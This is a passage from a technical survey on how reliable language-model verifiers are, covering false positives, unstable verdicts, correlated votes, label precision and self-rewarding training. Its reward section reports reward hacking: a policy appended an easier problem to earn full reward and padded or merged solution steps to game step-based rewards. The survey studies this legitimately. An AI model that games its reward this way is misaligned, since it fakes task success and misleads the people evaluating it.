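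Using a better verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy rose at first, then levelled off at about 0.65. When the solver was strong, GPT-4o was only slightly better than Qwen2.5-7B at filtering its answers, and neither raised the share of correct answers by more than about 10 percentage points.

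These models are now old, but the effect of solver strength also appeared in reasoning models and in a verifier with 235 billion parameters, so it is less likely to be limited to weak verifiers. Both solvers and verifiers have improved greatly since then, and the true negative rate depends on which improved faster, which we can't determine from 2025 figures.

### The kind of task

In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models checked generated feedback on students' faulty programs, and all of them had a low true negative rate. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary from AICET, the Singapore research centre involved, reports a true positive rate above 96% and a true negative rate below 25%. Overall accuracy still looked high because most of the feedback was valid.

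Verifiers are similarly generous when they score responses on a scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 verifiers on responses to 5,000 prompts. The scores bunched near the top of the scale and varied between runs. The paper's explanation is that most responses seem good when a verifier sees them alone.

Checklists narrow the question, but verifiers still make errors when using them. Gupta and Joshi compared one weak verifier with a panel of leading models. On medical checklists, the verifier credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and denied 6.8% of met ones. On scientific checklists, it credited 19.8% of unmet criteria and denied 4.4% of met ones. Verifiers are generally lenient, but there are exceptions. AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematics solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions in one test and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.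 The wrong solutions were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easy to spot.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found that the quality being judged mattered more than the model judging it. Four models scored news summaries from 1 to 5. Using summaries that people had also scored, the researchers found a margin wide enough to cover the gap between the model's score and the human score in at least 90% of cases. For each new summary, they then listed every score within that margin of the model's score.

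For relevance, the list contained about three of the five possible scores. For fluency and for consistency with the source article, it contained about 4.9, so the model's score ruled out almost nothing. The fluency result arose partly because nearly all the summaries were fluent, so there was little difference to detect. The consistency result is more worrying, because consistency is the closest of these qualities to correctness.

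### Why high accuracy can mislead

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, GPT-5 judged 48 proofs that a much weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, had written for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven of them.

GPT-5's judgements were 85% accurate, yet every proof it approved was wrong. Giving it a correct solution or taking a majority of five judgements didn't fix the problem. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, but the same arithmetic applies to any verifier that produces some false positives.

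Let π be the share of responses that are correct, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. The verifier's precision is then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

GPT-5's false positive rate here was 7/48, or about 0.146. If it also accepted every correct proof, its precision (the share of accepted proofs that are correct) would be 87% when half of all proofs are correct, 43% when one in ten is, and 12% when one in fifty is. Its accuracy would fall much less, from 93% to 87% and then 86%. Correct responses are rare on problems at the limit of what the solver can do, which is where a developer would most like help.

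The same researchers measured this directly on 204 competition proofs, few of which were correct. With a general-purpose prompt, a verifier from the Qwen3 family accepted almost every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter prompt raised that share to 58% but lost about 13% of the correct proofs.

With a third prompt, training the verifier on human verdicts raised its precision from 23% to 54%. But on difficult problems with a numerical answer, where half of the solutions were right, the same training only raised precision from 60% to 63%. The researchers suspect that the verifier had learned to recognise badly presented proofs, such as ones missing justifications, more than false mathematics.

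A test set can also make a verifier look more accurate than it is. On one collection of 292 proofs, the researchers tried a rule that needs no mathematics. It answers "incorrect" if the problem contains the word "triangle", "correct" if the proof contains a line of three dashes, and "incorrect" otherwise. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because the solvers often failed at geometry, and the models that wrote the most correct proofs often separated sections with dashes.

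*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar shortcuts in five public test sets, where a predictor that read only the surface form of the text reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 verifiers from nine providers and argues that the usual measure, raw agreement with the labels, overstates how discerning verifiers are because it includes agreement by chance.

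### Verdicts that change when nothing else has

Stability and validity are separate properties. A verifier is stable if it gives the same verdict each time it sees the same response, and valid if its verdicts depend on whether the response is right. A verifier that approves Response B in all of 100 runs is perfectly stable, whether or not the response is right.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured stability by having GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two responses 50 times, on each of 29 tasks. The flip rate is the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict:

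flip rate = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N

where the n's count the verdicts for each response and for a tie, and N is the number of runs. The average was 13.6%, but the typical task was much steadier, with a median of 4% for one model and 6% for the other. Eight of the 29 tasks had flip rates above 20% for each model, and the worst reached 56%. Yagubyan had deliberately chosen pairs of similar quality, both averaging more than 9 out of 10, so these rates are probably higher than a verifier would show on an ordinary mix of good and bad responses.

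Repeating the judgement reduces this noise. On average, the majority verdict from 11 runs matched the majority verdict from all 50 with 95% probability. Repetition doesn't remove the influence of the prompt, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

If one of the verdicts is right, the flip rate also gives a minimum error rate. A verifier that accepts a response on 86 runs and rejects it on 14 is wrong 14 times if the response should be accepted and 86 times if it should be rejected, and repeating the runs won't show which.

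### Verdicts that stay the same when they should change

One way to test a verifier's validity is to alter a response so that the right verdict changes, then check whether the verifier's verdict changes too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) did this with medical conversations, each paired with one clinician-written criterion. Mistral-7B wrote one response meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B judged both. Its verdict reversed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

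In a second experiment, the researchers kept the response and reversed the criterion. The verdict then reversed for 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's. Qwen2.5-7B is a small verifier from 2024, and Mistral-7B may sometimes have failed to write responses that differed on the criterion. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to stronger models, but they do show how little some verifiers depend on the text they are judging.

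Chen and colleagues designed a more careful version. Seven verifiers in four domains judged whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The researchers made two kinds of edit to the claims and measured

S = the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stayed the same

R = the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changed

People, not models, decided which edits should change the verdict. A high S alone is not evidence of validity, because a verifier that approves everything has S = 1 and R = 0. The researchers also prove that neither number limits the other. They therefore compared the verifiers at settings where S was at least 0.90. On average, S was 0.945 and R was only 0.319, so the verifiers missed about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed the verdict.

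Extending a claim from one river basin to all basins changed the verifiers' verdicts more often than replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves". The gap between the two kinds of edit averaged 12 percentage points and was in the same direction for all seven verifiers.

Small edits to a single sentence are hard to catch, and the same verifiers would presumably catch more of the cruder errors in ordinary wrong answers. But strong solvers often make errors this small. Changing "180/9 = 20" to "180/12 = 15" alters only a few characters of Response A but reverses which verdict is correct.

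### Nine verifiers and two votes

A panel of different models might help, since they may not share the same blind spots. Kohli tested how different models are in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Nine leading models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. Each pair had labels from 100 people.

If k verifiers make errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel carries about as much information as

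n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

independent verifiers. With k = 9 and the measured φ of 0.391, this gives 2.18. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so even a hundred more verifiers of the same sort would add less than half a vote.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 sentence pairs. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such case. A unanimous verdict on any of those pairs would have looked like the strongest possible evidence. Some of the 51 may be debatable, because people also disagree about how sentences relate. The task is also simpler than judging a long response.

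*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern on medical checklists. When a specialised decision model made an error, three language models repeated its verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. According to the abstract of *CARE*, a majority vote can amplify mistakes that verifiers share, such as a preference for long answers. *CARE* tries to estimate these shared influences separately from quality. Better ways of combining votes have so far closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and nine independent votes.

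When verifiers share a tendency to be too lenient, a simpler change may help more: a minority veto, which lets a few rejections outvote many approvals. AICET proposes this and reports that majority voting only slightly improved the checks on student feedback. A minority veto should catch more wrong answers, but it also gives each unjustified rejection more weight, so it suits verifiers that rarely reject correct answers.

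### Checks that need no labels

Several of these tests work on questions that nobody has answered. A developer can repeat a judgement, reword the prompt, swap the order of two responses, compare several verifiers or look for cycles, in which a verifier ranks X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. The edit tests, however, need someone to confirm that an edit changes which verdict is right, and Gupta and Kumar's lists of plausible scores need human scores to set the margin.

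*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* applied two of the label-free checks to 13 models, using 650 questions with six answers each. It measured how often a preference changed when the two answers swapped places, and how many preferences would have to change to give a consistent ranking. On the harder set, where one model had written all six answers, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases. People were inconsistent on about a third of the complex comparisons.

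Cycles can be rare on average but common for particular articles. When models judged coherence in Gupta and Kumar's study, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the possible triples were cycles. Yet between a third and a half of the articles produced at least one cycle, and for one article and model, 30% of the triples were cycles. A developer can find such cases without any labels and send them to a person.

More consistent verifiers tend to be more accurate. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy on two labelled tests was between 0.79 and 0.89. This is good evidence for using consistency to choose among verifiers when no labels exist, but it doesn't give any one verifier's error rate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small verifiers whose results were highly repeatable but tracked human ratings only weakly.

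This is because these checks compare judgements with one another and never with the facts. A verifier that always overlooks the leak will approve Response B on every run and under every wording, prefer it to Response A in either order, and rank it above A without any cycles. A second verifier that also overlooks the leak will agree with the first.

Contradictions are more informative than agreement, because a verifier that approves both "20 minutes" and "15 minutes" for the same tank must be wrong at least once. Checking for contradictions catches a verifier that approves everything, but not one that consistently approves only the wrong answer. To find that error, someone has to work out the right answer to at least some of the questions. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a verifier on such a sample before using it without references. Errors depend heavily on the solver and the difficulty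 of the problems, so the sample should contain responses from the solver the verifier will judge, on problems about as hard as those it will face.

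## Turning judgements into labels for training samples

A label is a judgement that a developer stores with a response so that a model can train on it later. It usually contains much less detail than the verifier's original judgement. The verifier may have written three paragraphs weighing whether the response was correct, but the training data will include only the label "correct".

### Four kinds of label

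The simplest rule keeps the responses that the verifier accepted and discards the rest. Training then makes the kept responses more likely by minimising

−Σᵢ wᵢ · log p(rᵢ | qᵢ)

where wᵢ is 1 for a kept response and 0 for a discarded one. A false negative does much less harm than a false positive under this rule, because it only wastes a sample.

A verifier that judges a solution step by step labels each step. In the solution "12 − 3 = 9, so 180/9 = 18 minutes", it labels the subtraction "correct" and the division "incorrect". Developers often use such labels to train a process reward model, a verifier that judges each step of a response rather than only its final answer.

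A preference between two responses gives a pair, with r⁺ preferred and r⁻ rejected. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, is a common way to train on pairs. It compares the model p with a frozen copy p₀ from before the training:

Δ = β · log[p(r⁺ | q) / p₀(r⁺ | q)] − β · log[p(r⁻ | q) / p₀(r⁻ | q)]

Δ grows as the model's probability of r⁺ relative to r⁻ rises above its starting value, and β sets the scale. Training minimises −log σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). This loss keeps falling however large Δ becomes, so training always pushes Δ higher.

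A soft label preserves some of the verifier's uncertainty. If w is the estimated probability that r⁺ really is the better response, the loss becomes

−w · log σ(Δ) − (1 − w) · log σ(−Δ)

which is lowest where σ(Δ) = w. With w = 0.7, training stops pushing once Δ reaches log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. For single responses, the developer can set wᵢ to a number between 0 and 1. All this helps only if the probabilities are roughly right, and a verifier that has overlooked the leak may be almost certain that Response B is correct.

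### How many of the labels are right

Suppose a developer has 1,000 responses, of which 400 are correct, and a verifier with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.7. The verifier accepts 360 of the correct responses. It also accepts 180 of the 600 wrong ones, because its false positive rate is 0.3. It therefore labels 540 responses "correct", with a label precision of 360/540, or 67%. The precision formula from the discussion of error rates gives the same result with π = 0.4, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.3.

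Rejecting more wrong answers would improve precision more than accepting more correct ones. Raising the true negative rate from 0.7 to 0.8 increases precision to 75%, while raising the true positive rate from 0.9 to 1 increases it only to 69%.

The label "wrong" is more reliable here, since 420 of the 460 rejected responses (91%) are wrong. Suppose the developer pairs an accepted response with a rejected one, and whether one is correct is independent of whether the other is. The pair then ranks a correct response above a wrong one 61% of the time and reverses that order only 3% of the time. Most of the remaining pairs, 30% of the total, contain two wrong responses, so the model learns to prefer one wrong answer to another.

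One improvement is to run the verifier five times and take the majority verdict. If the five votes are independent, a correct response passes with probability 0.991 and a wrong one with probability 0.163, so precision is 80%. If all five votes must be passes, these probabilities fall to 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and 0.3⁵ = 0.0024. Precision rises to 99%, but only 24% of the responses remain.

Requiring four votes out of five is a better compromise, with 95% precision and 39% of the responses kept. A correct response is three times as likely as a wrong one to be approved in a given vote (0.9 against 0.3), but a wrong response is seven times as likely as a correct one to be rejected (0.7 against 0.1), so two rejections outweigh three approvals. Only 27% of the responses that pass by three votes to two are correct.

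Strict filters also shift the data toward easier problems. In the survey by Gupta and Joshi, verifiers rejected about half of the correct responses to the hardest problems and almost none of those to the easiest. If five independent votes all had to accept a response, about 97% of the correct responses to the easiest problems would survive, but only about 3% of those to the hardest.

### Why shared errors undo the gains

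These gains depend on the votes being independent, and votes from the same model are far from independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled the same verifier repeatedly on deliberately tricky comparisons. The errors had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972 for models in the Qwen3 family and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. With the smallest Qwen3 model, one vote was right 46.3% of the time, three votes 47.5% and five votes 48.2%. Going from one vote to five therefore got only about eight more of the 419 comparisons right.

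Yang and colleagues predict the accuracy of such votes with a beta-binomial model. It gives each item its own probability θ that a vote on it will be right, and draws θ from a beta distribution:

θ ~ Beta(p·s, (1 − p)·s), with s = 1/ρ − 1

p is the accuracy of a single vote and ρ is the correlation between votes. When ρ is near 0, the verifier has about the same chance p of being right on every item. When ρ is near 1, almost every θ is close to 0 or 1, so the verifier is nearly always right on some items and nearly always wrong on the others. On two sets of comparisons, predictions based on the usual assumption of independence differed from the observed accuracy by a median of 0.078 and 0.093, while the beta-binomial model's predictions differed by 0.008 and 0.004.

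The same model applies to the five-vote example, separately for correct responses, with a mean acceptance rate of 0.9, and wrong ones, with a mean of 0.3. The table shows label precision and, in brackets, the share of responses kept. It assumes that both groups have the same correlation.

| Correlation | Majority | At least four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% (49%) | 95% (39%) | 99% (24%) |
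| 0.39 | 70% (53%) | 78% (44%) | 87% (35%) |
| 0.7 | 67% (54%) | 71% (50%) | 76% (44%) |
| 0.95 | 67% (54%) | 67% (53%) | 68% (52%) |

When the correlation between votes is 0.7, a majority of five is no better than a single vote. At 0.95, even a unanimous verdict adds only one percentage point, and it takes five times as many votes. The developer may not notice, because frequent unanimous verdicts look like a sign of quality. Using different models helps somewhat: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found an average correlation of 0.39 among them.

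Real verifiers can also have much worse rates than 0.9 and 0.7. In *Beyond Consensus*, where 14 models checked feedback on students' programs, a majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four models veto an item raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. If 40% of the feedback had been valid, those rates would give a precision of 48%. In fact about 92.5% was valid, so the precision was about 94%, hardly better than accepting everything.

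In the same experiment, about 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable, and the results depended on how the voting rule counted them. A rule that requires a certain number of approvals treats a missing verdict as a rejection, while a rule that counts vetoes treats it as no objection. When the researchers repaired the missing data, majority voting's largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback fell from 14.8 percentage points to 4.8, while the veto rule's results barely changed.

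Computing label precision requires π, the share of correct responses, which nobody knows without references. *Beyond Consensus* estimates it from the share a that the verifier accepts:

a = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

In the example above, a is 0.54, so π is (0.54 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.4. The researchers estimated each verifier's rates from five models' feedback, which people had already graded, and the largest error for a further model was 1.2 points. This corrects the total but doesn't identify the wrong labels. It also assumes that a verifier's rates are the same for every solver, which is doubtful because Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that verifiers catch far fewer of a strong solver's mistakes than of a weak solver's.

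### ScalePRM: step labels from repeated verification

*ScalePRM* tests in detail whether repeated judgements can replace reference answers as a source of labels. The researchers took 8,000 mathematics problems and had Qwen2.5-14B write eight solutions to each. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked the 64,000 solutions without seeing the reference answers. In each check, it explained and judged every step, then gave a final verdict on the solution.

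They compared several ways of turning these verifications into training data:

- Single verification uses one verification per solution as it stands.
- The outcome vote runs 16 verifications, takes the majority of their final verdicts, and keeps a random verification that agrees with it.
- The step vote also runs 16, but takes a majority on every step and keeps a verification that matches the majority at all of them.
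- Meta-critique has the verifier criticise its own first verification and merge the two into a revised one.
- The hybrid picks a verification by outcome vote and then revises it by meta-critique.

The two votes can select different verifications. Suppose most verifications of "12 − 3 = 9, so 180/9 = 18 minutes" mark the division as wrong, but one marks the subtraction as wrong. All of them end with "No", so the outcome vote, unlike the step vote, may pick the one that marks the subtraction.

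Each method produced about 63,000 examples, which the researchers used to train Qwen2.5-14B as a verifier. One version learned to output only the step labels and final verdict, and another also learned to write the explanations. They tested the verifiers on ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 mathematics solutions in which experts had marked the earliest wrong step, if any. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a verifier can't do well by approving everything.

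| Source of the labels | F1, labels only | F1, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Single verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Meta-critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Outcome vote | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Hybrid | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step vote | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Verification with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Surprisingly, the step vote beat labels made with reference answers, even though a reference usually helps a lot. Step labels have to locate the error, but according to the paper, a reference anchors the verifier on the final answer. For example, the solution "12 − 3 = 8, and 180/8 = 20 minutes" contains two errors and still gets the right answer, so a verifier given that answer may mark both steps correct. If the final answer is wrong, the verifier may mark sound steps incorrect.

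That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately. The step vote used 16 verifications per solution, while the labels made with references apparently used one. Sixteen votes with the reference might have done better than either. The step vote led by only 1.1 points in the labels-only version, although it was ahead on all four parts of the test in both versions.

Qwen3-32B made all of these labels, so the differences between the methods don't come from a stronger verifier. Scores fell when the smaller Qwen2.5-14B made the labels itself, to 65.1 for the step vote and 61.8 for a single verification. The 65.1 is below the 66.4 from reference-based labels, but those came from the larger model. It is still impressive, because Qwen2.5-14B scored only 52.2 on ProcessBench with ordinary prompting and improved by training on its own judgements.

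The researchers also labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions themselves, without seeing the automatic labels. The step vote agreed with their labels on 89% of the steps and a single verification on 76%, so voting removed more than half of the disagreements. If the errors had been independent and equally likely on every step, a majority of 16 would have reached about 98%, so much of the remaining disagreement probably came from errors that the verifications shared. The paper doesn't report how often the labels made with references agreed with the researchers' labels, a figure that would have tested the anchoring explanation directly.

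### Using the trained verifier as a reward

The researchers then used their verifiers to train a policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO on 17,000 other problems. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its format was valid and the verifier's final verdict was "Yes", and 0 otherwise. The policy's average score across six mathematics tests rose from 34.5% to 47.4%. When the policy was instead rewarded for matching the reference answers, it averaged 43.9%.

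Two of the six tests have only 30 problems each, so one lucky answer changes the score by more than three points. Averages over 16 answers per problem are steadier, and on those the policy trained with the verifier beat the one trained with an exact check on all six tests, with a mean of 45.2% against 41.4%. One likely reason the verifier did better, despite being imperfect, is that it can withhold reward from a right answer with bad reasoning. It had also learned from a 32-billion-parameter model, so the policy was receiving some of that model's knowledge.

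As a control, the researchers replaced the reward with a coin toss. Average accuracy on three of the tests stayed at 29.67%, compared with about 41% with the verifier's reward and 38% with reference answers, so the gain didn't come from the training procedure alone. Rewarding agreement with the policy's own majority answer worked at first, then collapsed after 150 training steps.

The verifier that wrote explanations had a lower F1 score on ProcessBench than the labels-only verifier (65.7 against 67.5), but it was the better source of reward for training the policy. The policy trained with the labels-only verifier reached only 44.1% on the six tests.

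The policy also found ways to earn reward without solving the problem. In early runs, it attempted the problem and then added a different one that it could already solve. The verifier judged the added problem and gave full reward. With both verifiers that judged solution steps, training rewards reached the maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. The researchers stopped this by requiring a strict format with one answer section, one boxed result and nothing after the answer.

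Attempts to reward individual steps created other loopholes. One version used

reward = 0.4 · (steps judged correct / all steps) + 0.6 · (final verdict)

A solution with one wrong step in four earns a reward of 0.3 even if the verdict is "No". Splitting the same work into 39 steps, with one wrong, earns 0.39. The policy learned to split its work this way, using 19 steps for one problem early in training and 39 for the same problem later. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the policy began putting its whole solution into a single step.

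The best step-based version neither rewarded nor penalized steps whose label conflicted with the outcome, such as a sound step in a failed solution. It reached 44.0% on the three tests. But without a penalty on the number of steps, it too led to increasingly long solutions, in which the verifier found few of the errors. The reward based on the final verdict was simpler, and it was stable once the format was fixed.

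All of this concerns mathematics, and the verifiers were built on models that had no special training in long reasoning. Generating labels for a new subject would take only more computing time, but 16 votes on the steps of a legal argument may not be as informative as they are in mathematics.

### Removing contradictions from preferences

Voting corrects labels one item at a time. Preferences among several responses to the same query can also be checked against each other, because they should be consistent. If A is preferred to B and B to C, then preferring C to A creates a cycle. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared every pair among four responses and found preference cycles in 5% to 9% of cases, with 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

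Their method draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison and leaves out ties. It then looks for an order of the responses that conflicts with as few arrows as possible. Finding the best order is slow in general, so the method uses a shortcut. It puts responses that never lose at the front and responses that never win at the back, and then repeatedly takes the one with the most wins minus losses. Finally, it deletes every arrow that points against the order and scores each response by

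sᵢ = remaining wins − remaining losses

Suppose the true order of five responses, from best to worst, is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the verifier gets every comparison right except that it ranks 5 above 2. Scoring each response by wins minus losses gives 4, 0, 0, −2 and −2, so the error creates two ties. Deleting that comparison is the only single deletion that breaks every cycle. The scores become 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3, which restores the true order.

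In simulations with 8 to 12 responses and random errors, 85.2% of the deleted arrows were errors, compared with about 20% of all arrows. The method is weaker on small groups. If three responses beat one another in a circle and each has the same result against everything else, the graph doesn't show which preference is wrong, so the choice of which arrow to delete is arbitrary.

Liu and colleagues used the scores as rewards to train Qwen3-14B. The trained model scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, against 51.6 with ordinary win rates and 49.1 before training. The standard deviation over five runs was about 1 point, so the improvement over win rates is modest. Reversing the suspect arrows instead of deleting them gave 51.0, which is worse than leaving them unchanged. This makes sense if the verifier was unsure about those comparisons, because reversing an arrow then replaces one guess with another.

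Judgements with few cycles can still be inaccurate. The prompt with the fewest cycles (2.3%) had the lowest accuracy (76.8%), and the prompt with the most cycles (6.7%) had the highest (85.7%). Cautious prompts produce more ties, and a tie can't be part of a cycle. Some cycles may be legitimate, when one response is more accurate, another clearer and a third more complete. A bias that the verifier applies consistently, such as a preference for long answers, creates no cycles, so removing cycles doesn't correct it.

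### Choosing the judgement that agrees with the others

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judge as A Judge*, apply consistency to whole judgements, including their reasoning. Their method, ConsJudge, was built for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It gives a verifier eight prompts, each with a different combination of four criteria: factual errors, completeness, coherence and agreement in meaning with the reference. Under each prompt, the verifier names the best and worst of several responses and explains why. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, then measures how close each judgement is to the others:

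Sᵢ = (1/k) · Σⱼ cos(Emb(jᵢ), Emb(jⱼ))

Here k is 8 and cos is the cosine similarity. The highest-scoring judgement becomes the preferred text, the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected text, and the verifier trains on the pair with DPO.

ConsJudge doesn't need anyone to label the judgements, but it isn't reference-free, because the verifier sees the correct answer while it judges. The paper's tests show how much seeing the answer contributes. Each verifier picked the best of several responses, and the researchers measured how often the pick was right.

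| Version | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Full ConsJudge | 52.3% | 53.6% |
| Preferred and rejected judgements chosen at random | 50.5% | 53.3% |
| Reference answer removed from the prompt | 41.1% | 46.6% |

Choosing judgements by consistency added 1.9 points for the smaller verifier and 0.3 for the larger. Removing the reference lowered their scores by 11.3 and 7.1 points respectively. That test somewhat overstates how much the verifiers need a reference, because both had trained with references and might have done better if they had trained without them. Still, the benefit from consistency looks small. Also, if there is no reference and six of eight judgements overlook the leak, those six will resemble one another and one of them will probably become the preferred example.

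### Sending selected items to people

Correcting a shared error requires information from outside the verifier, and people can supply it in small amounts. In *AURA*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) start with a verifier's preferences between pairs of responses and estimate the probability that a person would agree with each preference. They keep this probability as a soft label and reverse the preference if it falls below one half.

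AURA represents each pair by the difference between the winner's and loser's embeddings, taken from an existing reward model. A small network learns from the pairs that people have checked and predicts agreement for the rest. The method adjusts each prediction by looking at similar pairs and at how close the pair lies to checked examples. It then passes evidence from reliable examples to uncertain neighbours. If u is the current estimate for an uncertain pair, and m⁺ and m⁻ are the evidence arriving from examples where the verifier was right and wrong, the update is

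u′ = u + η⁺ · m⁺ · (1 − u)

u″ = u′ − η⁻ · m⁻ · u′

where η⁺ and η⁻ limit the size of each change. The method next sends people the pairs that are most uncertain, most influential and least like those already checked, and repeats the whole process with their answers.

AURA raised GPT-5.4's agreement with people's preferences between coding answers from 63.9% to 67.2%, using about 101 human labels for 2,949 pairs. Ordinary classifiers with 590 labels slightly lowered agreement. For the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, agreement rose from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 labels for 8,884 pairs. That gain is large for so few labels and varied by almost 10 points between runs, so it needs replication. The target was also human preference, and people don't always prefer the program that works.

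Selecting the pairs carefully added little. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier, the full AURA method raised agreement from 63.6% to 66.9%, while choosing pairs at random raised it to 66.4%. Passing evidence between neighbours mattered far more. Without it, the method reversed over two thousand preferences and agreement fell to 53.4%, below the original 63.6%. In simulations, AURA also did harm when the verifier's right and wrong preferences had similar embeddings and each embedding had many dimensions, because nearby examples then provided little information.

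Random selection has an advantage over the uncertainty score because it can also pick items on which the verifier's votes all agree. If the verifier approves Response B in all five votes, B will look like one of the safest items in the dataset, and a rule that sends only doubtful cases to people may never send it. A developer who can get 100 human labels should probably use some of them on items where every vote agrees.

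## Rewarding a model with its own judgements

In most of the training described so far, the verifier stayed fixed while a policy learned from its judgements. A developer can also use one model in both roles. The model writes several responses to each query, judges them as a verifier, and receives rewards based on those judgements. The update then changes the parameters used for both roles, and the loop repeats. *ALIVE*, which hides passages in a text, is one version of this method. Using one model removes the need for a second, and it may be the only option when no better verifier exists.

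It also carries two dangers. The solver and verifier may share mistakes, so Response B could earn full reward. The verifier may also become too lenient. With a fixed verifier, a policy can earn more reward only by writing responses that the verifier scores highly. When the solver and verifier share parameters, the model can also earn more reward by approving more of what it already writes.

### The majority answer as a label

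The simplest version, *TTRL* (2025), samples 64 responses to a query and treats the most common final answer as the label, so it needs no critique. A response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%, but they warn that this model may have seen the problems before.

They also report that at the start of training only 37% of the majority labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. To see how this can happen, suppose ten responses to the tank problem give 15 minutes twice, the correct 20 minutes once, and seven other wrong answers once each. The label is 15, which is wrong. The two 15s wrongly get a 1 and the 20 wrongly gets a 0, but the other seven responses correctly get a 0, so 70% of the rewards are right.

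If m is the share of responses that give the wrong majority answer and c is the share that give the correct one, then

share of correct rewards = 1 − m − c

When the label is correct, every reward is correct, so the two figures above imply that m + c averaged only about 13% on the wrongly labelled problems. The model's answers were so scattered that even the most common one was rare. *TR-ICRL* (2026) calls this effect the "lucky reward" and also reports it on AIME 2024, where 16.56% of labels and 71.71% of rewards were correct.

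The 92% sounds better than it is. In the example, GRPO gives the two 15s an advantage of +2 and every other answer, including the correct 20, an advantage of −0.5. The correct rewards only discourage various wrong answers, and the one answer that GRPO encourages, 15, is also wrong.

### Why long runs collapse

Rewarding agreement makes the model agree with itself more, so m grows. On a problem with a wrong label, 1 − m − c then shrinks towards zero, and reward accuracy falls towards label accuracy. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where reward accuracy fell from near 95% to about 80% while label accuracy stayed at around 70%.

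A developer who watches only the training reward will see it rise throughout, because a model that always gives the same answer earns full reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a run in which reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. With large training sets, every reward in that study based on the model's own outputs eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. Small training sets prevented collapse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found the same pattern, in which early gains matched those from true answers fairly closely before the model began optimising consistency instead of correctness.

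Average accuracy can hide the damage. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that three models together lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%, although average accuracy stayed flat or rose. Presumably the models became more reliable on problems they already tended to get right. Their method tracks two warning signs for each problem without a reference: the share of responses that give the leading answer, and how often the leading answer has changed in recent steps.

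Sampling more responses only partly solves the problem of wrong majority-vote labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong label. The sample may be too small to reveal the model's most common answer, or that answer may itself be wrong. A larger sample fixes the first problem, but when the most common answer is wrong, it makes the vote more likely to select that answer.

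### When wrong labels cancel out

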